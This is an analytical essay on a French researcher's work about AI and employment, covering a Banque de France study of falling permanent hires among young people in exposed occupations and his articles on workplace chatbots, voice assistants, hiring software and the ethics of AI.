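Borel starts from the view that AI mostly changes jobs rather than simply replacing them. The report cites a 2019 forecast by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that automation would eliminate 14% of its members' jobs over twenty years and profoundly transform another 31.6%. The figures for France were slightly higher, at 16.4% and 32.8%. In this approach, a job is likely to disappear if machines can do at least 70% of its tasks, and likely to change if they can do 50% to 70%. These are estimates of what is technically possible, not of what employers did.

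On 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published *Generative AI*, a study of hiring since ChatGPT appeared, for the Banque de France, the French central bank, and a laboratory on the future of work at the business school HEC Paris. They used administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026, and a central bank survey of how companies use AI.

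To rank occupations by exposure, they used a language model to assess how well generative AI could do the tasks in the French employment service's directory of occupations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The assessment took into account the expertise required and the need for physical presence or human contact. Translators, interpreters, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

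Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This gap of 20.8 percentage points narrows with age. Le Monde Informatique puts the fall in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed.

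75,000 fewer hires does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs, because departures can fall too. Suppose an occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. If hires fell by 28% and departures by 23%, it would hire 72 and lose 77. Employment would shrink by five, although 28 fewer people had got a permanent job there. This fits another of the study's findings, that companies reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from other companies in total number of employees.

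The study does not prove that AI caused the fall in hiring. The exposure ranking is based on what AI could do in an occupation, not on whether each employer used it. Other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates, may also have hit the same office jobs harder. The age pattern makes an AI effect more plausible, since beginners often do the routine written work AI handles well, but a general hiring slowdown would also affect newcomers first.

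DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) is similarly cautious. The French Treasury's economists say it is too early to determine the total effect, and companies still make only modest use of AI. But they see an apparent slowdown in young people's employment. They also report that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in the most exposed industries, finance and IT, though some companies use AI as an excuse for cuts made for other reasons.

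LaborIA's premise has therefore held up fairly well so far for total employment, but it is much less reassuring for people looking for their first permanent job. The design of LaborIA Explorer made this group easy to miss, because researchers who visit a workplace meet the people whose jobs have changed but not the applicants the employer decided not to hire.

Less hiring could also eventually affect the kind of cooperation Borel recommends. The aviation system depended on technicians who knew from experience which defects it would miss. Translators and journalists also need experience to correct a machine, and they usually get it in the junior jobs that employers now seem less willing to fill.

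## Talking machines, AI ethics and public debate

Alongside his work for LaborIA, Ferguson has written journal articles about who gains power when machines start advising or talking to people at work. His 2020 critique of the "enhanced organization" appeared in the *Nouvelle revue de psychosociologie*, according to Cairn.info. The same journal published his next article on the subject.

In the article *What the talking machine means* (2023), Ferguson, Stéphanie Messal and Nicolas Blanc examined three uses of automated speech: a system that dubs Indian telephone operators in real time to mask their accents, a voice assistant for industrial workers, and a bank's chatbot. They argued that, behind promises of efficiency and better working conditions, such machines feed cultural, organisational and male domination. They also doubted the relevance of the rules the European Union was preparing to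 bring these machines into line with fundamental rights.

In 2024 Ferguson studied how explaining an AI system can help people make it their own. *Explicabilité et conditions d'appropriation de l'intelligence artificielle*, which he wrote with Rodriguez and with Didier Chabanet and Damien Richard, who both work at business schools, covers three cases in process manufacturing, banking and the food industry. The cases came from an observation platform set up under the GPAI in 2020. He and his co-authors concluded that firms should involve workers at every stage of design, so that operators are never subservient to the machine or to experts.

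They call for "situated explicability", which ties explanations to the work people actually do. The aviation technicians in the LaborIA study, for example, wanted to know whether the system learned from the images they rejected, which they could not have learned from a general account of neural networks. The article also gives local managers a decisive role in helping their teams make sense of AI. This is realistic, but it leaves workers dependent on how much their manager knows and is willing to discuss.

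### Moral barricades

*Moraliser les machines communicantes* (Tassinari, De Martino and Ferguson, 2024) made a similar case about ethics. Carlo Andrea Tassinari studies semiotics, or how signs carry meaning, and Sara De Martino is a political scientist who used to work at ICAM. Their workplace cases came from Icentra, a project on "work-centred" AI, supported by the Occitanie region, that brought social scientists together with roboticists and AI developers. They looked at what a system does, how workers experience it, why management introduced it, and which laws and ethical norms apply to it.

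The sociologist Stanley Cohen wrote about "moral barricades" in 1972, in a study of the panic over British youth subcultures of the 1960s. Editors, bishops, politicians and accredited experts said what was wrong with the young and called on the authorities to restore order. Tassinari and colleagues think that talking machines now provoke a similar panic about dehumanisation, and that AI ethics texts are the new barricades. Laurence Devillers, who researches emotion in robots, has written eleven commandments for social robots. France's national committee on digital ethics advises manufacturers to limit how far chatbots resemble people. UNESCO warns in a report that female voice assistants that respond meekly to sexist insults make women look servile.

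Tassinari and colleagues object mostly to how such texts are written. The texts appeal to the values of all humanity, but small groups of experts decide what those values are, and designers then have to build them into the software before anyone uses it. This approach treats bias as an error that better data or a more diverse design team can remove. Tassinari and colleagues reply that no system will be neutral, because somebody always has to select the data. They argue that it is more useful to keep a system "contestable", so that people can challenge what it produces.

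They take this idea from Zacklad and Rouvroy's *L'éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses* (2022), which bases its "situated ethics" on the American philosopher John Dewey. For Dewey, values come from experience. People want something, then weigh its drawbacks against its benefits. If the judgement holds up over time, it becomes a norm, and the norm becomes abstract when people forget the experiences behind it. An ethical problem with a new technology is therefore a reason to re-examine its promoters' assumptions as well as to limit the damage.

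### Three workplaces

The first case is Zoé, a chatbot that answers questions from a bank's sales staff. They used to telephone an internal helpdesk, which was overloaded with repetitive calls. The bank introduced Zoé in 2014, relaunched it in 2016 and made it compulsory in 2019, so sales staff must now write to it before they can call a person. According to Zoé's designer, 85% of the helpdesk staff were women. A mostly female committee from the department chose the chatbot's name and its avatar, a pale-skinned doll in a suit. The helpdesk workers call one another its "mums".

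The committee followed the UNESCO report's advice to involve more women in design, but still ended up with the kind of female assistant the report warns about. Tassinari and colleagues interpret Zoé's appearance as a form of recognition. One employee explained that management usually imposed finished tools, whereas this one came empty and the staff put in what they wanted. The authors also point out that the bank had made assistance women's work long before it had a chatbot. They concede that Zoé may only give an impression of listening to the staff, while hiding the need to hire more.

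The authors say that participation made people accept Zoé, but they also report that its use rose sharply when the bank made it compulsory, so it is hard to tell how much participation contributed. Zoé also conflicts less with official advice than it appears to, because the French committee's recommendation on gender, as they quote it, applies to chatbots for public use, and Zoé is internal. The committee's separate advice against making chatbots too human does apply to Zoé.

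Sphynx, the second case, is a voice assistant that lets technicians record their work hands-free. Its designers present it as a moral alternative to voice picking in warehouses. It has a male voice and an animal logo, so the warnings about humanlike female assistants don't apply to it. But Sphynx recognizes only a few keywords, and sometimes misses even those. It did not recognize the technicians' own abbreviations and nicknames, which also marked them as members of the trade. It also repeats entries back, so a technician who says "Representative, Tom" hears that the representative is noted as Tom.

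Three electricity-network technicians and three production workers took part in trials of Sphynx, carried out in cooperation with its developer. Users began to insult Sphynx, thank it and address it with the familiar *tu*. The paper interprets this as resistance, because workers who had to speak like a machine made the exchange more bearable by treating the machine as a person. This could also backfire, since they then got angry with Sphynx as they would with somebody who refused to listen. Some of the insults may have been ordinary frustration, since people also swear at machines such as printers. The paper also warns that managers could use Sphynx to make technicians follow procedures to the letter, though this is a prediction rather than something observed.

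In the 2023 article, Ferguson, Messal and Blanc used the voice assistant and a bank chatbot as examples of domination. The 2024 article still treats Sphynx as a possible instrument of control, but focuses more on what workers do with the machines they are given.

The third case, Recrute+, is software for choosing between job applicants. It tests their reasoning, personality and motivation, and scores how well they match the job and the organisation. The supplier's scientific director advises recruiters to go ahead with candidates who score above 60%, be more careful between 50% and 60%, and stop below 50%. The director argues that recruiters' own biases lead to many bad and discriminatory decisions.

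One recruiter, whose employer requires the software, ignored the advice to use it for screening and looked at the results only later in the process, so that they would not bias the first impression. The recruiter also said that three-quarters of candidates disliked the personality questionnaire because it made them choose between descriptions that did not fit them. Another thought that candidates preferred ordinary interviews, even though structured tests would treat them more fairly. The paper concludes that removing bias does not settle what is fair, because a candidate may feel wronged by being categorised at all. However, it is based on interviews with two recruiters and the scientific director, and no candidates.

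### The researcher as spokesperson

Tassinari and colleagues conclude that the features these ethics texts warn against can help people make a technology their own and redefine what is ethically at stake. They give ChatGPT as a further example. By their account, most large companies and public bodies had banned it for work, but a survey by the consultancy Talan and the pollster Ifop found that 68% of people who used it at work in France hid this from their boss. Tassinari and colleagues see this secret use as a freedom workers have won for themselves, though some workers may also have been afraid of getting into trouble.

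If values come from practice, researchers cannot simply replace one set of expert principles with another. The authors borrow the philosopher Bruno Latour's idea of the social scientist as a diplomat, who collects many accounts of experience and compares them. They want researchers to represent the different values of workers, managers and designers, and to help them settle their conflicts where they arise. They recommend making the practices, and the ethics within them, visible.

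This role is more modest than the one Ferguson took with MAIAT, where specialists wrote the questions in advance but left the solutions to workers. It also depends on whom the researcher listens to. The Recrute+ case gives a full account of what recruiters value, but it describes candidates only through what recruiters say about them.

### The pause letter and large-scale risk

The article begins with a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tassinari and colleagues describe the proposed pause more broadly, as a moratorium on AI research.

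They compare it with the story of Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot Eliza in 1965. Eliza imitated a psychotherapist by repeating a user's keywords. In 1966 a psychiatric journal published a suggestion that a computer designed for the purpose could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was horrified, abandoned the project and became one of the fiercest opponents of AI research.

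In both cases, the authors see a "repentant inventor", a descendant of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein, raising the alarm. Their main example from 2023 is Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI at its start and was among the first to sign the letter. They note that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not and spoke of a new Enlightenment. They wrongly count Hinton among the letter's signatories.

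The comparison concerns the signatories' role and does not address whether they were right. An inventor with second thoughts may know something others do not. Still, words such as "panic" and "barricade" suggest the authors found the reaction excessive. They also cite the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who complains that principle-based ethics echoes outdated fears and avoids obvious risks.

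The article does not assess whether future AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, or whether a pause would have been a good idea. Ferguson wrote it with two co-authors, so its tone may not be entirely his. It shows that he is wary of alarm as a way of governing AI and more interested in what happens in particular workplaces, but not that he considers large-scale risks negligible.

### Harms that need rules in advance

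Some harms are difficult to see from inside one workplace. The recruiter who delayed looking at the scores valued instinctively liking a candidate, which the software could not capture. But relying on instinct can also lead to discrimination. The pattern may appear only after hundreds of applications, and the rejected candidates are no longer there to object. Zoé raises a similar problem, because the concern in the UNESCO report is the effect of people everywhere constantly giving orders to female assistants. The women on the bank's committee could decide how to represent their own department, but they could not settle that question for everyone else.

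Tassinari and colleagues answer part of this objection. They say that charters and regulations are useful but limited, and that relying on them alone hides the moral judgement of the people who use a system. They do not say whether a general rule or a local practice should prevail when the two conflict.

Zacklad and Rouvroy are clearer about the place of law, calling it "obviously" a legal problem when an algorithm disadvantages people whom the law protects from discrimination, though they add that indirect discrimination is hard to prove. They also want the people affected by a technology to form a "public" that helps to choose, design and govern it. Drawing on the philosopher Joëlle Zask's account of Dewey, they say such a public needs full information, freedom to investigate and guaranteed political rights.

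Somebody has to guarantee those rights before a dispute begins, so even situated ethics depends on some rules set in advance. The two approaches can then apply to different decisions. The law could require an employer using Recrute+ to check whom it rejects and let candidates challenge the result, while recruiters decide when in the process to read the scores. The name and face of an internal chatbot seem much safer to leave to the people who work with it.

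### Artificial simplicity

Ferguson (2025) returned to the fears around AI in *La simplicité artificielle*, an essay for *Constructif*, a journal of the French building federation. "Artificial simplicity" is his term for the fast, confident answers of generative AI, which are not always reliable or relevant. He draws on other people's research and sets out three promises about AI, each of which he thinks rests on a confusion.

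The oldest promise of AI is that machines will do everything people can do. In 1958 Herbert Simon expected them to do so within twenty years. Ferguson thinks this promise overlooks the part that the body and experience play in intelligence. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than perceive and move like a one-year-old. He also cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. In *L'IA se met au travail*, the slides for a talk, he adds that the unspoken part of a job grows with experience.

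Another promise is that AI will take over dull, dirty and dangerous tasks and leave people the interesting ones. The Villani report called this a historic chance to "de-automate" human work. Ferguson objects that managers often misjudge the tasks they call repetitive. Such tasks can help people learn a job and give them a feeling of mastery and some relief from harder work.

The most recent promise is that AI will make complex thinking simpler. Ferguson cites a 2023 OECD report in which chief executives, engineers and managers were among the people most exposed to AI. He also cites a February 2025 analysis by the AI company Anthropic of millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. AI supported a person's work in 57% of cases, and the person handed the task over in 43%. These figures cover only chatbot conversations, so they are weak evidence about newer AI agents that carry out long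 tasks by themselves.

Ferguson then describes three "moral panics", which he defines as disproportionate collective reactions. People worry that nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, that it makes confident mistakes, and that relying on it weakens the mind. On the last point, he mentions an MIT experiment in which people who wrote with AI assistants seemed to use their brains less, and absorbed their own texts less well, than people who worked alone or with a search engine. He also cites the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid, who doubts that such experiments can settle the educational value of AI. Benbouzid argues that students owe it to themselves to write because writing develops their ability to think and decide for themselves.

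Ferguson takes these concerns seriously, so "panic" is an odd word for them. He calls the lack of explanations a major limit on using AI in areas such as medicine and justice. He also notes that organisations praise critical thinking in principle but often prefer employees to carry out approved solutions. He concludes that making things simpler in the short term could prove a step backwards.

### Public work and the future of jobs

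Ferguson's public work includes the France Inter phone-in, his text for an online course and the Café IA module of March 2025. The module is for people who wonder how AI will change their work, or who want to introduce a system or organise a discussion at work, including the self-employed, human resources staff and employers' organisations. Its role is close to the diplomat's in the 2024 article, because it helps people work out their own positions together.

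Ferguson is cautious about predicting how many jobs AI will remove. In the 2025 essay, he cites Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation within ten to twenty years. He adds that other studies reached much lower figures, and gives no number of his own. In his slides, he notes that Simon's old forecast did not come true.

His view of which work is at stake has shifted more noticeably. In 2022, MAIAT treated the removal of repetitive tasks as a reassuring sign. By 2025 he was defending some of those tasks and emphasising that AI had become most relevant to highly skilled work. The essay appeared a year before the Banque de France study of falling permanent hires among young people, but its defence of routine work is especially relevant to beginners.
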